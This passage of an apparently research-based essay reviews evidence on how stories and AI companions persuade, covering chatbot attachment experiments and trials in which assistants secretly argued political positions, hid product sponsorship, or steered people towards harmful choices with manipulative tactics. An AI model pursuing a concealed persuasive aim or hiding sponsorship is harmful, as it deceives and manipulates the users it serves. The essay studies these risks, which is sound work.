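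McClaran then ran an experiment in which 188 people got a message about daily stretching in either historical fiction or science fiction and fantasy. She expected the genre to affect how surprising the message was, and the surprise to affect how much people resisted it. The results did not support either expectation. When she looked at the data again, she found that genre had influenced how strongly people suspected that the message was meant to persuade them, and that this suspicion was related to their attitudes and to their plans to stretch. That is a reasonable lead, but it did not come from a planned test. Stretching is also an odd choice for studying resistance, because hardly anyone objects to it.

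A better test of transportation comes from Oschatz and Marker (2020), who combined 14 experiments in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*. Each experiment compared a single story with a plain message, such as a brochure that lists reasons. About half of them measured how absorbed people were. The part of a story's advantage that runs through absorption is

indirect effect = a × b

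where a is how much more absorbing the story was than the plain message, and b is how much more persuasive the messages were for absorbed people. Oschatz and Marker put a at 0.21 and b at 0.05, which gives about 0.01. The remaining advantage of the story was 0.13. Transportation therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the total, and at follow-up its contribution was no longer distinguishable from zero.

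These are rough estimates from a few studies, and absorption is hard to measure with a questionnaire. The studies also didn't randomly assign people to be absorbed, so those who already agreed with a story may have enjoyed it more. Still, the best-known explanation of why stories persuade seems to explain only a little of their effect.

### Stories against plain messages

The same experiments give the best available estimate of the advantage of stories over plain messages, which the table shows in standard deviations (SD) with 95% confidence intervals.

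| Outcome | Straight afterwards | At follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All outcomes together | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |

An advantage of about 0.15 SD is real but modest. The dramas in the previous section outperformed irrelevant messages, or no message, by 0.24 SD on average. The two averages come from different studies, but together they suggest a plain message would also have had some effect. Stories had no clear advantage in changing beliefs, which suggests that a brochure can convey a fact about as well as a soap opera.

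Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists. It could persist even if the effects of stories fade, as long as brochures lose influence at the same rate, and this is how they interpret their results. But it is doubtful that even the advantage lasts. When they compared follow-ups conducted after one to 180 days, the advantage was 0.002 SD smaller for each additional day. They describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it comes to 0.12 SD, which is most of the advantage.

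The results for fiction are also weaker. In the seven experiments with fictional stories, the average advantage was only 0.07 SD immediately afterwards and 0.08 SD later, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Nearly all 14 experiments were about health, and each tested a single exposure, so none resembles a serial that Sam follows for a year.

*The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviews 30 earlier reviews. It found an overall advantage for stories and evidence that entertainment can change health behaviour, but the evidence was mixed when stories were compared with statistics.

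Unlike a story or a leaflet, a companion can also respond to what a person says. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people either read a 200-word message written by a chatbot or discussed the same kind of political issue with one. The conversations were more persuasive than the messages, by 41% with one model and 52% with another. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with the first model remained.

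These conversations seem to have worked quite differently from how stories are thought to work. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes packing a conversation with factual claims as a key way AI changes attitudes. A chatbot that does this gives people more to think about and can reply to their objections. Sam's companion could use both stories and facts, telling him about Col's bad night and then answering his questions about alcohol and sleep.

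### People do become attached

Affection for characters is also an important part of the theory of resistance, and an AI companion may inspire more affection than any soap opera character. For affection to give a companion influence as the theory describes, people would have to become attached to it, trust it more because they are attached, and change their minds more as a result. Evidence of attachment is easy to mistake for evidence of the other two steps.

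The most careful experiments on attachment come from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. They started with an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking. They then added some amount of that direction while the model was working:

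steered activity = normal activity + λ × relationship-seeking direction

At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers could have used written instructions instead, but a user can undo those by asking the model to talk like a close friend. Their method mostly withstood such requests.

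In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. A separate trial of 1,506 people used the same model variants but had only one session, with a follow-up about a month later.

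The next table compares people in the month-long trial who had a relationship-seeking model with those who had a relationship-avoiding one. The differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| The AI understands me and I feel connected to it | +10.3 |
| I feel sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
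| I am likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| I want to discuss problems with it, or have acted on its advice | +2.7 |
| I feel comfortable sharing personal thoughts with it | +2.5 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Attachment did not depend on enjoyment. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people grew sadder when the week's conversations ended, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. About 23% of participants came to miss the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 11 who discuss emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model instead of politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

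The length of exposure seems to matter a great deal. In the single-session trial, a relationship-seeking model had no significant effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later. At the end of the month-long trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so that comparison is weaker than the comparisons within each trial. Participants were also not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking models than to the cold ones, so some may have done it only out of politeness.

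Attachment peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and people liked the most effusive model less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their own model at about λ = 0.28, which is not far from the peak.

Two features of the design make it harder to tell what people were responding to. First, the table compares warm models with deliberately cold ones, so part of each difference may reflect dislike of the cold ones. Second, steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. Some participants may therefore have become attached to the chatbot because it agreed with them. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used.

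Other work suggests that people can become attached to a chatbot not designed as a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes substantial changes in people's preferences about emotional support, although they were not using a companion app and nobody had prompted the AI to be supportive. Few studies so far have good comparison groups. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that two of the strongest long-term studies on whether companions displace human company had no comparison group that went without AI.

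Even so, there is good evidence that people become attached to chatbots. The average effects are modest, but most participants in these trials were not lonely users who had sought out a companion, and who could react more strongly.

### Memory matters less than expected

Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most measures of attachment, though it led participants to see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. Participants could easily tell whether their chatbot had a memory. One possible reason for the small effect is that a friendly manner gives an impression of memory. Even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a relationship-seeking model thought it was considerably more personalised than those without one did.

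In a second experiment with a similar result, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had no information about people in the first group, summaries of earlier conversations with those in the second, and profiles of those in the third, based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and lives. Closeness to the chatbot rose with each session at about the same rate in all three groups.

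The number of personal details in people's messages increased faster when the chatbot remembered previous days, although these people did not report being more open. A drinks company might find those details useful even if sharing them did not make Sam feel closer to his companion.

Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row. But if remembering someone's life created much closeness by itself, the three groups should have come to differ in how close they felt to the AI. Five days may be too short for a difference to appear, and so may a month. Nobody has yet tested a chatbot with several years of memories.

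### Do attached people trust more?

The evidence that attachment leads to trust is much weaker. Trust can also mean several things. Sam might trust his companion with a secret, trust that it wishes him well, or trust that what it tells him about alcohol is correct. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who get emotional support from AI, also distinguishes trust from familiarity. Familiarity can feel like trust, but people can have it without considering whether the benefits of depending on something outweigh the risks.

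Among people who already use chatbots, attachment and trust seem to be linked. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites an interview study which found that trust and self-disclosure grew as relationships with companions deepened over time. It also describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start were more dependent on it later. Trust may therefore lead to attachment at least as much as attachment leads to trust.

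Closeness and trust could also have a common cause. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports experiments in which people felt closer to a chatbot when it was warmer and when it was more competent. A competent chatbot also deserves more trust, so closeness and trust would rise together over a month of good answers even if neither affected the other.

Some people may also respond warmly to any chatbot, even one that does little to encourage it. Hwang and colleagues had 110 users of AI companions talk once a week to a plain chatbot the researchers had built. People's views of their own companion predicted their views of the new chatbot, and by the third week the two sets of views had begun to converge.

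Researchers can test whether warmth causes trust by varying a chatbot's warmth, and the results so far are discouraging for the theory. In *CompanionSim* (2026), participants rated chatbots instructed to behave like companions slightly lower than others for likeability and for cognitive trust, which concerns reliability more than affection. The drop was mostly among women. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt much better understood by the relationship-seeking models but found them no more helpful.

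In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured trust and persuasion in the same people. They asked 407 British adults to imagine a city that was considering a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. Participants then talked to an AI assistant that used prepared arguments against the experts. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and in either tone it explained things to some participants through their jobs or hobbies. Neither the warmth nor the personal examples significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant.

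The neutral assistant was already fairly friendly, and a few emojis don't reproduce a month of companionship, so these experiments can't rule out that a deeper bond increases trust. But deliberately making chatbots warmer has not reliably made people trust them more, and the link between bond and trust among existing users could easily arise because people bond more with chatbots they already trust.

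### Do attached people change their minds more?

In the flood barrier experiment, the neutral assistant without personal examples lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal examples alone weakened the effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the assistant with both was about as persuasive as the one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise and tailoring may have revealed an intention to persuade, which would fit the theory of resistance well, but they did not test that explanation.

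The assistant's style hardly affected decisions. In every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. They had no personal stake in an imaginary city, so this is weak evidence of how easily they would change a decision that affected them.

People who thought the assistant competent changed their confidence more, while those with more emotional trust in it changed less. The two kinds of trust had a correlation of nearly 0.8, which makes their effects hard to separate, so the second result may not count against the idea that affection persuades. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the conversation, so people may have called the assistant competent because it had convinced them.

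Over the five days of Akbulut and colleagues' study, people reported feeling closer to the chatbot and more inclined to take its advice. But the researchers did not test whether the people who grew closer were the ones who took more advice, and people may have learned from experience that the advice was good. Personalisation again did not help. After the first session, both groups with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the group without one, though the gap later narrowed.

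Akbulut and colleagues wonder whether this was reactance to an unfamiliar chatbot that seemed to know too much. That may explain the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire, but not the other group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to tailor their answers, and those instructions may have made the advice worse.

The researchers also ran a small test of how uncritical participants had become. The chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants thought they would earn a bonus for plausible ones. People with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible ideas than other participants. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many unplanned comparisons and could be due to chance.

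Of these trials, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closest to showing that a bond brings influence. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or used no AI. Most people preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the sycophantic AI narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) compared with the neutral one. Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for about 59% of this change, while feeling more certain did not help explain it. People became more willing to ask the AI for advice, which is different from believing what it says.

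Attachment could still matter a great deal, even if each attempt at influence is no more persuasive than a stranger's would be. If it makes Sam open the app every evening and ask his companion about things he used to ask his sister, the operator gets far more chances to influence him.

Chatbots can also be persuasive without closeness. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and others with one that was not. They liked both equally, but only the first changed their views. The changes were very large and had grown two weeks later, an unusual result that needs repeating with more people. Closeness doesn't guarantee persuasion either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), hidden arguments had almost no effect,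 even though participants had already been using the assistant before the persuasion began.

Changing someone's mind may not change what they do, either. In the experiments on political action, how much the AI changed people's attitudes was unrelated to how much it changed their behaviour. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. So a companion might convince Sam that he drinks too much without changing how much he drinks.

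None of these experiments varied the strength of people's bond with a character or companion and then tested whether a stronger bond made the same persuasive attempt more successful. Kirk and colleagues did collect such data but have kept the results for a separate paper. Every week, their participants discussed a moral dilemma with the chatbot and talked to it about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. If people gave more when their chatbot had been seeking a relationship with them, that would be the first direct evidence that attachment itself makes a companion more persuasive.

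## Experiments in which an AI pursued a hidden aim

Several experiments have tested whether an AI can change people's minds or choices without telling them that it is trying to. Eight weeks of hidden arguments hardly changed what Americans thought of an economic policy, but a few minutes with a chatbot that was secretly promoting certain books changed what many shoppers picked. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people came to the chatbot to discuss the subject. That matters for companions, which have more influence than an ordinary assistant over the topic of conversation.

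### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The most realistic test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla published in November 2026. They built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences, so the chatbot had some information about them from the start.

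Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the assistant through paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a confidential instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The other two groups, 1,738 people in total, had the same assistant without the instruction. The researchers assigned one of these groups, 632 people, to a single conversation during the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and about four in five took part.

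The hidden instruction told the assistant to mention basic income only when a conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs or money, and to do so briefly and at most once per conversation. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural, and if one at the end of a reply seemed forced, the system deleted it before the participant saw it.

The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm views on it, and it relates to many everyday conversations about work, money and AI.

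| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in views on basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| "Trying to persuade" | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| "Biased" | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |
| Typical number of words about the policy in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

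The open conversation changed views about ten times as much as the hidden arguments. The hidden arguments may have had no effect, since the 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. Seven surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

One reason is that the assistant rarely got a chance to make them. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This nearly doubled the share of conversations that mentioned basic income, but 40% of the group still saw no mention of it in the full eight weeks.

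The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes all the people whom the arguments never reached. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60% who encountered the subject, because some mentions did not take the assigned side.) If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, then

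effect on those reached = 0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. If the people reached had changed their views as much as those in the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD. So rarity explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

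In a separate test, the two models behind the assistant changed people's views of basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD when they argued openly, so weak models do not explain the result. The hidden arguments were weak, though. They were about a quarter as long as the open ones, and those against basic income often began by conceding its benefits. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for these arguments heard more than twice as many as the third with the fewest openings, but their views changed by no more.

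Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas someone with the slanted assistant might have last heard about basic income a month earlier. The hidden effect was 0.10 SD among people who had a conversation suited to the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had one within a week. People's choice of topics determined which group they were in, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but the difference is what one would expect if each mention had a small effect that soon wore off.

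A side experiment better shows what happens when the subject is certain to come up. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues randomly gave each participant's assistant a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for people's mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect in the main trial and nearly half that of the open conversation. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was close to zero after nine.

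The researchers did not register this experiment in advance. They also compared the slanted assistant with a balanced one, which may have changed people's views too, so the effect compared with no conversation is unknown. Still, the result suggests that an undisclosed slant can change the views of people who are already discussing a subject, and that secrecy was not the main obstacle in the basic income trial.

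### What the users noticed

The hidden instruction changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of basic income. People whose assistant had the instruction were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary version to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also about 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These averages include the 40% who never encountered the subject, so those who heard the arguments probably reacted more strongly.

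But they trusted the assistant as much as the other participants did, and sent about as many messages. The number of messages is weak evidence of loyalty, because the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Participants had also agreed at the start to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

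The trial did not settle whether trust makes people easier to persuade, a question that matters more for companions than for assistants. The effect was 0.060 SD among participants who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among the rest, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38). The experiments on attachment did not settle the question either.

Users do not always rate an AI lower for misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI. Velez and colleagues' assistant always argued against the user's own view, which may be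 why some people found it annoying. A hidden aim could be much harder to notice when the AI argues for something the user already half believes.

### How strong open persuasion can be

AI has also been persuasive in experiments other than the open conversation about basic income. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted them by nearly 14. In a separate test, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

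The AI seems to have won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also found that information made models more persuasive. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, including storytelling. Giving it personal information about the user added less than half a point to an effect of 8.5 points. But the advantage of facts may depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the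 same instruction helped Claude and Grok but made OpenAI's GPT models considerably less persuasive. Every model it compared with campaign advertisements was more persuasive than the advertisements.

If open persuasion works largely through the number of claims, an AI that hides its aim has to give up much of its persuasive power. Sam would soon notice if every episode of his hotel serial included 37 facts about alcohol. His companion could still argue at length whenever he asked about alcohol, but then he would know what the conversation was about.

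The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would drop from 0.36 SD to about 0.05 SD, not far above the hidden effect. Nobody knows whether it did, because Velez and colleagues cancelled their planned follow-up after seeing how small the hidden effect was. The tenfold gap is therefore between a fresh effect and one that had partly worn off, so it is weak evidence of which approach changes people more over a year.

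### Chatbots that quietly promote a product

Operators can expect most models to help them sell. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which the operator gently nudged 23 leading models, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) had already shown that such steering can affect what people choose.

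*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the best recent experiment. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and the readers believed they would receive the one they chose. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the books on offer as sponsored. One group saw labels on the sponsored books. The other four groups didn't know that any were sponsored, and differed in what helped them choose.

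| What helped people choose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot that listed them first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| A chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

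The chatbot told to hide its promotion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 14 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot. That is about 0.3 SD, close to the effect of the open conversation about basic income. Without the instruction to hide the promotion, the increase was 34 points, so hiding it reduced the effect by more than half. Even without that instruction, fewer than one in four people reported any bias.

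The chatbots did much of this by attaching warnings to books without a sponsor or describing them flatly. Conversations in which they did so more were more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. This tactic is harder to spot than praise, because a reader who may question a chatbot's enthusiasm for one novel is unlikely to wonder why it says so little about another.

These readers would have accepted any of several books, so the chatbot had no firm preference to overcome, and a wrong choice would have mattered little to them. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, about two thirds took the dollar, whichever version of the chatbot they had used. People kept promoted books as often as others, which Salvi and colleagues take as evidence that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But since most people preferred the dollar, there was not much conviction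 in any group. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5% of the people who had talked to a promoting chatbot gave up a book they had first decided to keep.

In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot worked personalised advertisements into its answers to 179 people. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements more highly than ordinary ones, but once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they found it manipulative and intrusive. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an operator has treated users fairly.

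Shoppers may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table of the options defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Sam could use this if he asked his companion which beer to buy, but not if it told him a story, because a story has no list of options to inspect.

### Hidden aims in personal advice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), some of the 233 participants talked to a chatbot about emotional problems, such as a conflict with another person. These are closer to what people tell a companion than politics or novels are. Each problem had one good response and three harmful ones, such as blaming oneself. With a neutral chatbot, 13% of decisions shifted to a harmful response, compared with 42% when the chatbot was secretly steering people towards one. Yet most people called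 the manipulative chatbots helpful, and fewer than 10% mentioned suspecting an ulterior motive, although nobody had asked them directly.

The problems were imaginary, which probably made people more willing to accept bad advice. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the hidden aim, because the neutral chatbot helped people choose well and some of the gap comes from the lack of that help.

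Sabour and colleagues gave one version of the chatbot a list of psychological tactics, and it did no better than a version that had only the hidden aim. Results varied by topic in a much larger set of experiments from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In these experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal, and others read cards that were just as one-sided. On policy and investments, the model generally changed more minds than the cards, and instructions to use manipulative tactics added little. On supplements, the model clearly outperformed the cards only when it had those instructions, and then only in reversing people's preferences.

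The same experiments bear on the charity that wants Sam to drink less and never reads the conversations. In the policy discussions, the researchers told one version of the model to pursue its goal without deceiving anyone, and they suggested no manipulative tactics. By an automated count, 8.8% of its replies still used at least one such tactic, most often an appeal to fear or guilt or an attack on some group of people. When the instructions called for these tactics, the figure was 30.3%. So a charity that supplies only a goal may find that the AI sometimes uses guilt to pursue it, possibly without being any more persuasive.

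### From an assistant to a companion

In the eight-week trial, a hidden instruction hardly changed users' minds about a policy, but that may not tell us much about Sam's drinking. The assistant in the trial mostly had to wait for users to raise a suitable subject. Forcing a subject into unrelated conversations, as Grok did in 2025, makes the agenda obvious, but a companion can write the subject into the plot. The serial takes place in a hotel with a drunk owner, so alcohol can come up every evening without seeming out of place.

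The social media experiment is therefore probably a better guide to a companion's influence than the main trial, though Sam would be hearing a story rather than an argument. It suggests an effect of perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 SD on attitudes while the subject keeps coming up, similar to the range for educational dramas. Neither of Velez and colleagues' experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show whether a companion could get Sam to drink less.

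A companion may also have years instead of weeks to influence someone. In the trial, the effect did not grow over time, and people who heard more arguments were no more persuaded, so there is no basis there for expecting a small weekly effect to add up over hundreds of weeks. But a companion could keep renewing a small effect before it fades. Sam's views might then remain slightly different from what they would otherwise have been for as long as he keeps listening.

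Long experience of a companion would protect Sam only if he could find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of science and logic questions with an AI. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. When they did not learn the answers, the AI that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. Sam gets good feedback on some things, such as how he slept, but almost none on whether his companion has been fair to a rival brand of beer.

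The trial's instruction was also milder than a determined operator's might be. Velez and colleagues changed only the model's instructions and did not train it to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind the most, then sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models they tested. A drinks company with access to Sam's purchases could train a similar system on them.

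Evidence from real relationships in which an AI has a hidden purpose is scarce. The closest experiment simulated a "pig-butchering" scam, in which a fraudster befriends someone before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than they trusted human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked (Prada, 2026, *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*). This is worrying, but the experiment compared two kinds of scammer, so it does not show how much befriending participants made them more likely to comply.

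Some writers doubt that this persuasive ability has had much effect outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This is a reasonable challenge to claims about elections, where people would notice a large swing and look for its cause. It is less reassuring about a private companion, because if Sam and a few thousand others switched beer brands, hardly anyone outside the company would know.

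The drinks company also has an easier task than the charity, so its hidden agenda is probably more likely to succeed, even though its aim is worse. It only has to influence which beer Sam buys when he was going to buy one anyway, which is much like choosing between novels. The charity wants him to give up something he enjoys.

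## What has been observed in deployed companion chatbots

Researchers wrote the hidden instructions for the chatbots in these experiments and knew what to look for. Operators of deployed chatbots rarely publish their instructions, so outsiders have to infer an agenda from the chatbots' behavior. One exception is SnehAI, an Indian chatbot on sexual and reproductive health, which has a documented purpose and was developed directly from an educational drama.

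### Dr Sneha on Messenger

SnehAI is a chatbot that speaks as Dr Sneha, the heroine of *Main Kuch Bhi Kar Sakti Hoon* (I, A Woman, Can Achieve Anything), a serial that ran for 183 episodes between 2014 and 2019. In the serial, Dr Sneha leaves a lucrative practice in Mumbai and returns to her village after a forced abortion kills her sister. The Population Foundation of India, the organization behind the serial, put her on Facebook Messenger in 2019 with a British company, AI for Good, so viewers who had known her for years could write to her and get an answer. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) write in *An Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Young People’s Sexual and Reproductive Health* that the aim was to extend her media personality as "a trusted friend".

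The chatbot SnehAI warmly welcomes users as Dr Sneha, mentions her hospital job and her projects in the village, and then asks them to choose from a menu. Wang and colleagues explain that the menu is meant to make sure people understand they are talking to a chatbot. This is weak AI disclosure, because the menu has to correct the impression, given by the greeting, that Dr Sneha is a real person. The name SnehAI is another clue, and an "About me" page introduces her as an avatar.

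Many users addressed the chatbot as "Dr", "Ma'am ji" or "didi" (older sister), though they may have been playing along or being polite. Some asked where she was, asked to talk in person or requested her WhatsApp number. This suggests that the menu had not made it clear to everyone that she was a chatbot, although nobody asked users what they thought they were talking to.

Wang and colleagues explain that the privacy policy comes at the end of the "About me" section because "the goal is to promote health-related communication". In other words, the developers put it where it was least likely to stop people confiding. Confiding carried a real risk, and the same study gives the hypothetical example of a controlling husband who finds his wife's questions about injectable contraception in the chat history. People still found the policy. The logs record about 96,000 interactions with it, compared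 with 62,000 with the stories, but we can't tell from them whether anyone read it before typing something private.

### What 8.2 million messages show

Between May and September 2020, SnehAI and 135,263 users exchanged 8.2 million messages. The chatbot sent 62% of them, some because of a technical error, and about four in ten of the users' messages were menu taps. The average user spent 7.6 minutes with SnehAI, spread over about two sessions.

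In Wang and colleagues' breakdown, users typed about 1.6 million messages, and the software matched 99,936 of them, about 6%, to a health topic. The software will have missed some questions, particularly misspelled ones in a mix of Hindi and English, but much of the rest was probably small talk. The breakdown therefore does not support the paper's description of almost half of the incoming messages as "deeply personal questions and concerns".

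In SnehAI's logs, more than half of the messages matched to a topic were about sexual practices, consent or unplanned pregnancy. Stories, games and videos together made up only 7% of interactions. Most of SnehAI's teaching was therefore closer to an advice line than to a lesson delivered through entertainment, since users raised the subject themselves and could see what the conversation was about.

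Although the serial was about women's empowerment, 93% of the chatbot's users were male. A few men asked which tablets they could give to girls who were unwilling to have sex. Unlike a broadcaster, a chatbot's operator learns that such people are in the audience and has to decide what to do about it.

Wang and colleagues collected no data directly from users and measured no outcomes, so they cannot say whether SnehAI changed anyone's behaviour, such as by leading them to use a condom or visit a clinic. The study's authors included Arvind Singhal, who had helped to list the ethical dilemmas of educational drama, and representatives of the organisations that built SnehAI. They openly acknowledge the gender gap and the missing user data, but their conclusion that SnehAI is "a powerful testimonial" to AI for social good goes well beyond what usage figures can support.

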